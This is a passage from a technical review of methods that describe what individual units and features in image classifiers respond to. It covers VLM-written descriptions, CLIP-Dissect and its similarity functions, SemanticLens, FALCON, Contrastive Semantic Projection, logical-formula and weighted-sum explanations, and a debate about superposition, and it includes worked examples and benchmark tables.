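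This technique, called steering, produced weaker descriptions on its own than exemplars did. For Gemma 3, generated pictures activated the feature more than random photographs 68% of the time. The figure rose to 84%, the best result, when the researchers amplified the feature while showing the VLM the exemplars with heatmaps. This combination adds almost no computation to an ordinary prompt with exemplars.

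Steering also gave better descriptions as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. However, Ferrando and colleagues applied it only to encoders that were already part of a VLM. A stand-alone classifier such as ResNet-50 has no language model attached that could describe its features.

### Cost, training data and wording

| Route | Descriptions needed for training | Work per unit | Wording |
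|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | about 60,000 | 15 images through a ResNet-101 and a small text model | free, but in practice short and from a small vocabulary |
| Describe-and-Dissect | none | captions, several language-model calls and 50 generated pictures, about 39 seconds in total | one to five words, based on what the captions mention |
| VLM with exemplars | none | one prompt, typically with 5 to 20 images | set by the prompt, from a four-word label to a sentence |
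| Steering | none | one prompt with a blank image | free, but only for the VLM's own encoder |

MILAN required a large set of annotations, which Hernandez and colleagues have already collected and released. Running it takes only small models, so it remains practical for describing very large numbers of units in networks trained on everyday photographs. For most other purposes, a VLM with exemplars is the better starting point. It needs no new annotations, takes the images as direct input, and can be adapted to a new field by changing the model or the prompt. Bai and colleagues point out that the final step of Describe-and-Dissect can choose among candidate descriptions from any method, including a VLM.

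Even a full sentence leaves out part of what the exemplars contain. Gu and colleagues measured how much is lost with their image-pair test, giving GPT-5.6-Terra either the exemplars or only the description it had written from them. The exemplars led to more correct answers in all eight combinations of dataset and vision model. With DINOv3 features, using the exemplars instead of the description raised accuracy from 61.5% to 67.4% on photographs of cars, but only from 74.1% to 74.7% on ImageNet, where everyday words fit the features better.

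Some of that advantage may come from matching pictures by overall resemblance, which requires no understanding of the feature. Gu and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing test pairs that the vision model represents as very similar. The gap also widened when they added weakly activating images and reconstructions with the feature turned up and down. On 200 bird features, the pictures then scored 72.9%, while a sentence written from the same material scored 67.1%. Storing the exemplars alongside the text is therefore worthwhile for fine-grained features.

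Free wording also makes units hard to count or search, because two units with the same function can receive different phrases. *NeuronEye* (2026), a system that uses sparse autoencoder features to help a VLM answer questions about images, deals with this after labeling the features. An external model labels each feature from the image patches that activate it most strongly. A text encoder then turns the labels into vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups labels with similar meanings into shared concepts.

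## Choosing a label by CLIP similarity

A fixed concept set avoids the problem of wording because every unit gets its label from the same list. However, a unit cannot get a label that isn't on the list. Network Dissection had this limit too, but with CLIP, extending the list only requires adding a line to a text file.

### CLIP-Dissect

The simplest method of this kind is CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng, and later papers still use it as a baseline. It needs a network, a probing set of N images and a concept set of M words or phrases, by default the 20,000 most common English words. It has three steps:

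1. CLIP embeds every image and every word. The inner product of image i and word j goes into row i and column j of a matrix P, so each column shows how well one word fits each image.
2. The network processes the same images. The mean activation of the unit on each image gives a vector q of N numbers.
3. A similarity function compares q with every column of P, and the unit takes the word whose column matches best.

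The method involves no training, and P is the same for every unit, so CLIP has to run only once. On one Tesla P100 graphics card, CLIP-Dissect labelled 3,904 units across five layers of ResNet-50 in 3 minutes and 50 seconds. MILAN took 55 minutes on the same hardware, and Network Dissection took more than four hours.

The accuracy of the labels depends heavily on the similarity function. Oikarinen and Weng tested four, including the cosine similarity between q and a column of P. Another, rank reorder, measures how closely the word and the unit agree on the order of the images. It reassigns the unit's activations so that the image that fits the word best gets the highest activation, the next best gets the second highest, and so on. The score is minus the distance between the reordered list and the original, so a perfect match scores zero.

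The other two functions use the same idea as MILAN's score, which rewards a description for fitting this unit better than it fits units in general. MILAN needed two trained models for this, whereas here CLIP supplies both terms. For each image x, CLIP acts as a classifier over the whole concept set. A softmax (exponentiate each entry in the image's row of P, after multiplying it by a constant a, then divide by the sum) turns the row into probabilities p(t | x) that add up to 1. Weighted pointwise mutual information, or WPMI, multiplies these probabilities over the set B of images that activate the unit most:

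The WPMI score of a label t is log p(t | B) − λ log p(t), where p(t | B) is the product of p(t | x) over the images x in B.

The term p(t) is the average of p(t | B) over all units in the layer, so a word that fits most units' exemplars gets a lower score.

WPMI needs a fixed number of exemplars, and Oikarinen and Weng use 28. But the right number probably differs between units. SoftWPMI therefore gives each image a degree of membership m in the set, between 0 and 1, and replaces the factor p(t | x) with

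1 + m (p(t | x) − 1).

The factor equals p(t | x) at m = 1 and equals 1 at m = 0, where the image has no effect. In practice, m falls linearly from 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for the rest. The factor cannot fall below 1 − m, which is 0.002 for the top image and 0.03 for the hundredth. A single exemplar that CLIP scores wrongly therefore cannot rule out a word, and lower-ranked exemplars can lower a word's score less than the top ones can.

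### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a unit responds to herons, the probing set has four images, and the concept set has three words.

| Image | Activation | "heron" | "bird" | "stilts" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heron in reeds | 8 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| heron in flight | 6 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| duck on a pond | 1 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| car park | 0 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

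The activation column is q, and the last three columns are P. For WPMI, B contains the two heron images, and I set a = 10 and λ = 1, the values that Oikarinen and Weng use for SoftWPMI. The layer averages p(t) are also invented.

| Word | Cosine | Rank reorder | p(t given B) | p(t) over the layer | WPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heron | 0.88 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 1.24 |
| bird | 0.85 | −2.5 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
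| stilts | 0.96 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.35 |

Cosine similarity picks "stilts", even though its CLIP similarity to both herons is the lowest of all the labels. Its values for the duck and the car park are even lower, which makes its column the closest in shape to q. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that cosine similarity has this problem in general, because it puts too much weight on images that do not activate the unit. Most images in a real probing set do not activate the unit.

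Rank reorder cannot separate "heron" from "stilts", since both put the four images in the same order as the unit does. WPMI leaves out the duck and the car park. "Bird" fits the two herons slightly better than "heron" does, but it also fits many other units in the layer, so WPMI chooses "heron". SoftWPMI could give the duck a small weight. The duck's probability for "heron" is 0.33, so a membership of 0.1 would multiply the product for "heron" by 0.93.

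### The test on output units

Nobody knows the correct label of a hidden unit, so Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the 1,000 output units of an ImageNet ResNet-50, whose correct labels are the class names. They used the class names as the concept set and the ImageNet validation images as the probing set. SoftWPMI labeled 95.0% of the units with exactly the right name, compared with 89.8% for rank reorder, 87.0% for WPMI and 15.9% for cosine similarity.

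When the list does not contain the class names, an exact match is usually impossible, so Oikarinen and Weng measured each label's similarity to the class name in the vector space of a sentence encoder, where 1 means identical. The table shows the results with SoftWPMI.

| Probing images | Concept set | Similarity to the class name |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | the 1,000 class names | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | 20,000 common words | 0.53 |
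| ImageNet | 10,000 common words | 0.47 |
| ImageNet | 3,000 common words | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
| Broden | 20,000 common words | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 common words | 0.37 |

Network Dissection scored 0.30 and MILAN 0.28, but these scores depend on the encoder. With CLIP's own text encoder, CLIP-Dissect with 20,000 words scored 0.79 and Network Dissection 0.69, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than any single score.

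The first two rows differ only in the concept set, yet the score drops from 0.97 to 0.53 because a list of single common words lacks most ImageNet class names, such as "sea lion". The method then returns the nearest word it has, without indicating that a better one is missing. Expanding the list from 3,000 to 20,000 words adds only 0.11, while supplying the right 1,000 names adds 0.44 more. For a specialised model, a few hundred terms from its field would probably help more than thousands of everyday words.

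The probing set also matters. Using CIFAR-100, a collection of very small photographs in 100 classes, lowers the similarity from 0.53 to 0.37. With the class names in the concept set, accuracy falls from 95.0% to 46.2%, which is still surprisingly high because CIFAR-100 has no dog or bird classes. CLIP-Dissect found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It named two heron units correctly from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, whereas a captioner would have described the animals shown. Presumably some of these pictures share a shape or colour with a heron, which slightly raises both the unit's activation and CLIP's similarity to the word "heron".

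Labels can change even between samples from one probing set. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) ran CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection on 100 random resamples of the probing images for a ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect gave more varied and abstract labels and sometimes found concepts that Network Dissection missed. Network Dissection's labels were more stable, possibly because the method also uses the location of the activation within the image.

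The output-unit test probably overstates the method's accuracy, since output units are the easiest to label. Oikarinen and Weng also chose WPMI's settings based on their performance on this same layer. The method still outperformed Network Dissection on a second network, a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. It correctly named 58% of the 267 output units whose class name appears in Broden, compared with 44% for Network Dissection, which had the advantage of Broden's human labels.

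Oikarinen and Weng tested labels for hidden units indirectly. For each image, they took the unit in the last hidden layer of ResNet-50 that contributed most to the prediction, and guessed the class whose name was closest to that unit's label. The guess was right for 10.3% of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels, 3.4% with Network Dissection's and 2.3% with MILAN's. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Even perfect labels would score well below 100%, because the unit that contributes most to a prediction often responds to something other than the class itself.

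CLIP-Dissect gives every unit a label, including units with no clear function. Oikarinen and Weng suggest discarding labels with a SoftWPMI score of 0.16 or less, a cut-off they set from their own ratings of 500 units. By this standard, 78% of the units they examined in ResNet-50 and 70% of those in the Places365 ResNet-18 have a simple explanation.

Because the method compares whole images, it can also confuse a concept with the objects that usually show it. In early layers, it gave the label "zebra" to a unit that probably detects stripes and "underwater" to one that probably detects blue. It missed a white-background unit altogether.

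### SemanticLens and the average exemplar

SemanticLens, introduced in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, deals with this by cropping. It traces the unit's activation back to the pixels and cuts away the parts of each exemplar that contributed almost nothing. CLIP then embeds the crops, and their average represents the unit:

ϑ = (1/K) Σ φ(x_k),

where φ(x_k) is the embedding of exemplar k and K is usually 30. The idea is that the shared concept appears in every crop and survives the averaging, while backgrounds vary and partly cancel out.

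To choose a label, the method takes the cosine similarity between ϑ and each phrase, such as "an image of a close up of fur", and subtracts the similarity between ϑ and the same template with no concept in it. If this difference doesn't exceed a set margin for any concept, the unit stays unlabelled. Because each unit has one vector, a researcher can also search by word, for example typing "watermark" to find the units whose vectors lie closest to it.

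When a sparse autoencoder works on CLIP embeddings, its features can be labelled without exemplars, because each already has a direction in the space that CLIP shares with text. *CFM* (2026) describes the usual shortcut, labelling each feature with the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to that direction. This ignores how features relate to one another, so CFM offsets a specific feature's direction by that of its broader parent before choosing a word.

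The SemanticLens paper compares its method with CLIP-Dissect on 200 final-layer units in each of five ImageNet classifiers. An image generator made 40 pictures of each concept in the list. A label scored 1 if its pictures activated the unit more than those of any other concept, and 0 if they activated it least. At their best settings, CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.59 and SemanticLens 0.54. SemanticLens did better on four of the five networks with concepts from PACO, a dataset with many object parts such as "mug handle", where cropping should help most. CLIP-Dissect did better on all five with concepts from Broden.

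SemanticLens had its largest losses on the VGG networks, an older family of classifiers whose units tend to have less coherent exemplars. A plain average gives every exemplar equal weight, whereas SoftWPMI can give less weight to a stray one. Wording the concepts as "a photograph of a ..." raised SemanticLens from 0.50 to 0.54 and CLIP-Dissect from 0.58 to 0.59.

In early layers, neither method did much better than random labeling. In the first block of a ResNet-50, with Broden's concepts, random labels scored 0.51, SemanticLens 0.53 and CLIP-Dissect 0.57. The units there responded about equally to pictures of most concepts on the list, so a good label could score little higher than a bad one.

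### FALCON and the words to discard

Averaging removes features that vary between exemplars, but not those they share by accident. If a unit responds to cardboard boxes and most of the boxes in the probing set have a cat inside, averaging keeps "cat" along with "box". *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with FALCON, which compares the exemplars with similar images that do not activate the unit.

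FALCON crops the exemplars around the active region and looks up the five closest captions for each crop in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images with captions. It splits the captions into nouns, verbs, adjectives and noun phrases. To score a word or phrase, it takes the highest CLIP similarity between each crop and those of its captions that contain the term, or zero if none do, and averages these values over the crops. Terms that score above 0.08 become candidates.

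FALCON then looks for images on which the unit's activation is below average while the rest of the layer responds much as it does to the exemplars. These images should contain everything in the exemplars except the unit's concept. FALCON captions them the same way and deletes any word that appears in both lists. For one unit that responds to komondors, a dog breed with a white corded coat, the highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37) and "dog" (0.30). Both also described the weakly activating images, so FALCON dropped them and kept "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded".

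In a study with 115 units, people chose FALCON's words as the best description 86% of the time and MILAN's 13% of the time. But they were told to choose words that fit the activating images and not the others, and FALCON, unlike MILAN, selects words for that property.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* also points out that deleting words outright is too coarse, because a word can be partly relevant to a unit. Another weakness is that FALCON covers few units. Kalibhat and colleagues require more than ten strongly activating images per unit, and only about 20% of units meet that requirement. For the rest, they describe groups of units, since images that activate two units at once often have more in common. *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates several description methods, could apply FALCON only to layers 2 to 4 of a ResNet-18.

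### Contrastive Semantic Projection

In April 2026, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (CSP) brought the idea back in a form that works for any single unit. CSP uses contrastive images first to generate candidate labels and then to choose among them.

The first stage prompts a VLM with two grids, one of exemplars and one of contrastive images. Adding the contrastive grid made the labels more varied, raised their CLIP similarity to the exemplars by 1.0%, and lowered their similarity to the contrastive images by 0.6%. These shifts are small, but they can decide between two close candidates. One feature's exemplars showed women in many settings, and the VLM gave broad labels about human activity when given only these. When the prompt also included the contrastive images, which mostly showed men, the labels consistently named women.

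The second stage extends SemanticLens. Each exemplar x⁺ has a partner x⁻, its most similar contrastive image. All embeddings have length 1. Before averaging, CSP subtracts from each exemplar the part of its embedding that points in the same direction as its partner:

v(γ) = φ(x⁺) − γ ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩ φ(x⁻).

The angle brackets denote the inner product, and γ sets how much of the partner's direction is removed, from none at γ = 0 to all of it at γ = 1. CSP then sums these vectors over all pairs, weighting each by the unit's activation on the exemplar, and picks the candidate whose inner product with the sum is highest.

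A simplified model shows what this removes. Suppose an exemplar's embedding is α c + β f, where c is the direction of the unit's concept ("carton") and f that of something that often appears with it ("cat"). Suppose also that the partner shows only the cat, so its embedding is f. The inner product of the two is then α⟨c, f⟩ + β, and substituting it into the formula gives

v(γ) = α c + (1 − γ) β f − γ α ⟨c, f⟩ f.

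(The published version leaves out the α in the last term.) The middle term is the cat's contribution, which shrinks as γ grows and vanishes at γ = 1. The last term is an unwanted side effect, because it removes whatever the carton's direction has in common with the cat's.

The candidate scores below use invented values (α = 0.5, β = 0.8 and ⟨c, f⟩ = 0.1) and assume that the two words lie exactly along c and f.

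| Strength γ | "carton" | "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Half strength is enough to change the label from "cat" to "carton". In this model, the method can go wrong when the partner contains part of the unit's real concept, because the subtraction removes that part too. For this reason, CSP at full strength labelled an elephant feature "elephant tree", which half strength corrected to "African elephant". Half strength also worked better than full strength in a study of skin lesions, where exemplars and partners had nearly identical CLIP embeddings.

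### How the methods compare

The main experiment covers channels in the last stage of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and the features of two sparse autoencoders trained on a CLIP vision transformer. One autoencoder allows only 64 active features at a time (top-k), and the other uses an ordinary sparsity penalty. The experiment uses the 200 units with the highest average activation from each of these four models, so its results may not carry over to units that are rarely active. The concept set is the class names of ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet. The comparison includes CLIP-Dissect, SemanticLens and Linear Explanations, a 2024 method that describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts.

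The first table gives each unit's mean activation on pictures generated from its label, as a percentage of its highest activation on the probing set. Each cell shows the result with only the class names as candidate labels, then, after the arrow, the result with the VLM's contrastive candidates added.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | Autoencoder, top-k | Autoencoder, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
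| CLIP-Dissect | 31.1 → 38.9 | 36.2 → 40.3 | 53.2 → 57.8 | 33.4 → 33.3 |
| SemanticLens | 28.2 → 34.1 | 35.3 → 39.8 | 50.4 → 53.6 | 29.0 → 30.8 |
| Linear Explanations | 31.0 → 35.2 | 34.6 → 36.9 | 53.7 → 56.8 | 29.2 → 31.4 |
| CSP, γ = 0.5 | 31.2 → 38.7 | 37.4 → 41.8 | 57.3 → 62.2 | 32.3 → 33.8 |
| CSP, γ = 1 | 34.4 → 41.2 | 37.1 → 41.7 | 57.2 → 62.0 | 34.7 → 35.3 |

CSP at full strength beats the three older methods in every column. Its margin over CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-101 is smaller than the standard error of about two points, but the overall gain was significant in a paired test over all the units. CSP at half strength is less reliable, and does worse than CLIP-Dissect on the ordinary autoencoder when the list contains only class names.

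Adding the VLM's candidates to the list improved scores more than changing the method did. On average, CSP scored 6% higher than CLIP-Dissect in relative terms. Adding the candidates raised scores by 10% across all methods, and by 8% even when the VLM had seen only the exemplars. With the longer list, CSP chose a VLM-written label for 95 of the 200 ResNet-50 units. The concept set also made the largest difference in the output-unit test.

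The second table gives two other scores, averaged over the four models. AUC measures how well the unit's activation separates 500 random photographs from pictures generated using the label, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The simulation correlation compares the unit's activations on held-out real images with SigLIP's estimate of how well the label fits each image.

| Method | AUC | Simulation correlation |
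|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 → 0.88 | 0.237 → 0.251 |
| SemanticLens | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.233 → 0.248 |
| Linear Explanations | 0.87 → 0.88 | 0.276 → 0.283 |
| CSP, γ = 0.5 | 0.85 → 0.89 | 0.244 → 0.258 |
| CSP, γ = 1 | 0.87 → 0.90 | 0.242 → 0.257 |

Linear Explanations has the highest simulation correlation, and its lead is larger than the differences among the other methods. It fits its concepts to the unit's whole range of activations, which this score measures, whereas CSP works from 30 exemplars and their partners. Each method does best on the score closest to its aim, so CSP is the better choice for finding a word that makes the unit respond strongly, and Linear Explanations is better for predicting the unit's activation on an ordinary image. Even so, a correlation below 0.3 leaves most of the variation unexplained, regardless of the method.

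CSP's benefit comes from pairing each exemplar with its own contrastive image, so that it can remove a cat from one picture and a sofa from another. On ResNet-50, with the class names alone, CSP at full strength reached 34.4. With the same images, a softer version of FALCON, which lowers a label's score by its similarity to the average contrastive image, reached 29.6. Subtracting the average contrastive embedding from the average exemplar embedding reached 28.4, hardly above SemanticLens.

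The best strength γ depends on the model. On ResNet-50 the score rose steadily up to γ = 1, while on the top-k autoencoder it peaked at 58.4 with γ = 0.9. There is no established way to choose γ in advance, so it is best to compare a few values on held-out images. Adding exemplars also lowers CSP's score less than SemanticLens's. Going from 30 to 100 exemplars on ResNet-50 lowered CSP's score by only 4%, about the same as for CLIP-Dissect. Both CSP and CLIP-Dissect give weaker exemplars less weight.

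All of these convolutional results come from ResNets, and CLIP-Dissect seems to do worse on vision transformers. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested it on 100 units from each of several models, also measuring AUC with generated pictures. CLIP-Dissect scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on four ResNets, but 0.74 on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and 0.76 on DINOv3. Their own method, LINE, can propose concepts outside its starting list and scored 0.94 on both transformers. They report that on average 25% of the concepts LINE found were missing from the predefined vocabulary.

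## Describing units that respond to several things

Most of the methods described so far give a unit one phrase, based on the images that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng show a channel in the last stage of ResNet-50, unit 136, that responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. "Snow" describes its top images correctly, but a reader relying on that label would wrongly expect the unit to be inactive for a dog on a lawn.

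Weaker responses also affect the classifier's output. When Oikarinen and Weng set channels to zero, the half of the images that activated a channel least accounted for about 23% of its effect. The tenth that activated it most accounted for 39% in the last stage but only 12% in the first layer, hardly more than a random tenth would. A description based on top images therefore leaves out the most in early layers.

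An invented example shows what different kinds of description can express. The probing set has 10 images of dogs, 10 of cats and 80 of other things. The unit outputs 3 for every dog, 2 for every cat and 0 for everything else. Its ten strongest images are all dogs, so a captioner would write "dogs". The table gives scores for this label and three alternatives. IoU here is computed over whole images instead of pixels, and it depends on the activation threshold above which the unit counts as active.

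| Description | IoU, active above 2.5 | IoU, active above 1 | AUC | Correlation with activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| cat | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| dog OR cat | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 3 × dog + 2 × cat | – | – | – | 1.00 |

### Logical formulas

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection by joining its concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The score is still the IoU, now between the unit's mask and the pixels whose labels satisfy a formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many formulas to try them all, so the method uses a beam search. It starts from the best single concepts, combines each with every other concept, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length.

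Mu and Andreas used formulas that combine several concepts to describe the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, and longer formulas added little. Network Dissection had labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula includes pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, and its IoU is 0.17. The unit seems to detect sports fields in general, which is hard to infer from the label "bullring".

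Longer formulas have more ways to fit a unit's mask, so a higher IoU does not show that the unit has several roles. Mu and Andreas therefore read the formulas of 128 random units themselves. They judged that 31% of these units responded to at least some unrelated concepts. In another 28 units, the words looked unrelated but the images had something visible in common. For example, Broden has no label for vertical rails, and a unit that detects them got the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". A single well-chosen phrase would describe these 28 units better than a list.

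The activation threshold limits which responses a formula can describe. In the table, "dog" is the best formula when only activations above 2.5 count, and "dog OR cat" is the best when the threshold drops to 1. Mu and Andreas use the top 0.5% of activations, so their formulas can miss a weaker second response, such as unit 136's response to dogs. Their search can also miss the best formula because it keeps only ten candidates at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) proposes a search that is certain to find it.

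*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which needs no threshold and uses labels for whole images instead of pixels, so it also works for units that have no activation map. INVERT searches for the formula with the highest AUC. To calculate the AUC, it pairs every image that fits the formula with every image that does not, and finds the share of pairs in which the image that fits activates the unit more. In the example, the cat images form 900 such pairs. The cat image activates the unit more in 800 of them, and the other 100 are all pairs with dog images, so "cat" scores 0.89. A standard significance test for the AUC shows whether a label does better than chance.

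AUC favours narrow descriptions. "Dog" scores a perfect 1.00 even though it leaves out half of the images that activate the unit. To counter this, INVERT users can require a formula to cover a minimum share of the images. With a minimum of 15%, "dog" no longer qualifies and "dog OR cat" is chosen instead.

Broader formulas usually score lower on real units. For unit 88 of an ImageNet ResNet-18, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" covers 0.3% of the 50,000 probing images and has an AUC of 0.96. Even at that score, an image of these vehicles ranks by activation below about 2,000 images of other things on average. When the formula must cover at least 1% of the images, it becomes "public transport OR motor vehicle" without cars, and the AUC falls to 0.82.

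INVERT gave the correct class name to 73% of the output units of this ResNet-18, compared with 19% for Network Dissection, which had to use crude masks made from bounding boxes. This supports using AUC to choose a single label, but it does not test the formulas, because an output unit has only one correct name.

### A formula for each band of activation

La Rosa and colleagues also use formulas, but they label each band of a unit's activations separately. K-means clustering divides the activations into five bands, and a beam search finds a formula of three concepts for each. With two bands, the invented unit would get "dog" for the upper band and "cat" for the lower one. These labels describe both roles and show which concept activates the unit more strongly.

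Some real units respond to one theme across all activation bands. Unit 455 of a ResNet-18 responds to streets in every band, and the settings become more specific as the activation rises. Unit 368 instead responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different bands.

Labels for the lowest bands are usually uninformative about the unit. In the lowest band, 93% of the ResNet-18 units that La Rosa and colleagues examined had labels like "black OR blue OR grey", as did 37% in the second-lowest. The same labels appeared when they ran the method on untrained networks, so these are what the search returns for random activations. They also get high scores, with an average IoU of 0.27 in the lowest band and 0.09 in the highest, probably because large areas overlap by chance. Users of this method can identify such labels by also running it on an untrained copy of the network, and discard those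 that turn up in both.

A faster search makes the method practical. It takes under two minutes per unit for a single band, while the original search took over an hour. The result is still hard to read. Oikarinen and Weng object that it gives each unit 15 concepts, which interact in complicated ways.

### Weighted sums

Oikarinen and Weng's method, Linear Explanations, describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. To predict the unit's activation on a new image, the method multiplies each weight by the probability that the image shows that concept and adds the results. Unlike a logical formula, the sum predicts how strongly the unit responds.

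The method first needs to know which concepts each probing image shows. There are two sources for this:

- **Dataset labels.** Human labels are used directly, with broader categories added for ImageNet and CIFAR-100.
- **SigLIP.** The model scores every image against a list of 8,438 class names, Broden labels and common nouns. A calibration step turns these scores into probabilities that match ImageNet's human labels as closely as possible.

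The fitting then has four steps:

1. Split the probing images into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.
2. Fit a weight w for every concept at once on the training images. The fit minimises the squared error of the predicted activations plus λ(0.99 Σ|w| + 0.005 Σw²), a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
3. Build a short list. Try adding each of the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights, and keep the one that most improves the correlation on the validation images. Stop at ten concepts, or when the best addition raises the correlation by less than 0.02.
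4. Refit the weights of the chosen concepts without the penalty.

For the invented unit, the search picks "dog" first, with a correlation of 0.81. Adding "cat" raises the correlation to 1.00, so a third concept cannot improve it.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the descriptions by simulation, using a different SigLIP model to predict the activations. The table gives the average correlation between the predicted and real activations on the test images, across all units in the second-to-last layer of each network.

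| Network | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Weighted sum, dataset labels | Weighted sum, SigLIP | Concepts per unit, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 4.3 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | – | – | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 6.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | – | – | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
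| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | – | – | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 1.5 |

The comparison favours weighted sums because they can use up to ten concepts and are fitted to predict the whole range of activations, while the older methods give one phrase and target only the highest activations. But the number of concepts cannot fully explain the difference in scores, because on ViT-B/16 the sums average fewer than two concepts and still score twice as high as CLIP-Dissect.

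Some of SigLIP's advantage over dataset labels comes from using related models to write and test the descriptions. When Oikarinen and Weng used CLIP for the simulation instead, the SigLIP version's score on ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30. It still scored highest, ahead of dataset labels at 0.25 and CLIP-Dissect at 0.17. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* tested other units with a different concept list and found a much smaller lead over CLIP-Dissect.

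A harder test replaces the unit's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the network's loss changes. A score of 1 means the loss does not change, and 0 means the predictions are no better than always using the unit's average activation. On ResNet-50, the SigLIP version scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02, so even the best of these descriptions captures very little of what the unit contributes to the output. Oikarinen and Weng think this is largely because many units have no simple explanation, though a better simulator or better descriptions would also help.

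Describing a unit with a weighted sum of concepts assumes that each concept adds to the activation independently, which may be false. For a photograph of a dog and a cat together, 3 × dog + 2 × cat predicts an activation of 5, but the unit's activation might stay at 3. If a unit responds only to dogs on snow, a sum of "dog" and "snow" wrongly predicts some activation for a dog without snow and for snow without a dog. Describing such a unit requires a formula with AND, or a concept set that contains "dog on snow".

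### When to write more than one phrase

Linear Explanations adds a second concept only if it clearly improves predictions on images not used to choose it, which is a reasonable default for any method. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that many transformer neurons get short descriptions because they are either very easy to describe or so hard that adding concepts doesn't help. Readers can tell these two cases apart by checking the correlation.

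One phrase may cover everything in a list, so it helps to look for one before accepting the list. If the unit described as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, it should also respond to a railing on a bridge, which the formula does not mention. If it does, "vertical rails" is a shorter and more accurate description.

When no single phrase fits all of a unit's exemplars, they can be sorted into groups and each group described separately. One way to group them is non-negative matrix factorisation, which rewrites a layer's activations as sums of a few recurring patterns. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used it in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* to split the 300 images that most strongly activate a unit into ten patterns. They showed the resulting images to people, but a captioner could also describe them.

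### How many units need several descriptions

Estimates of how many units respond to unrelated concepts vary widely. Mu and Andreas found 31% when they looked only at the highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues looked at all five activation bands and put the figure at about 85%, though they call this judgement subjective. They counted a unit if even one band had an unrelated label.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Cammarata in October 2026, argues that neurons mix unrelated concepts much less than researchers had thought. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, had earlier helped establish the view that neurons mix concepts in this way. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same one. Much of the evidence came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier whose last layer had almost no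 neurons that were easy to interpret. Cammarata updated its architecture without changing its size or training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role grows through related steps. His example is a language-model neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The best-known mixed neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both. It would then be like the vertical rails case, where a list of objects misses the one visual property they share.

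If superposition is right, neurons in smaller networks should combine more unrelated things. Cammarata trained versions of the updated model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the small ones covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of one type, but did not combine unrelated things. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a more extreme test in which Cammarata cut one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10, retrained the network, and found that all ten were still interpretable.

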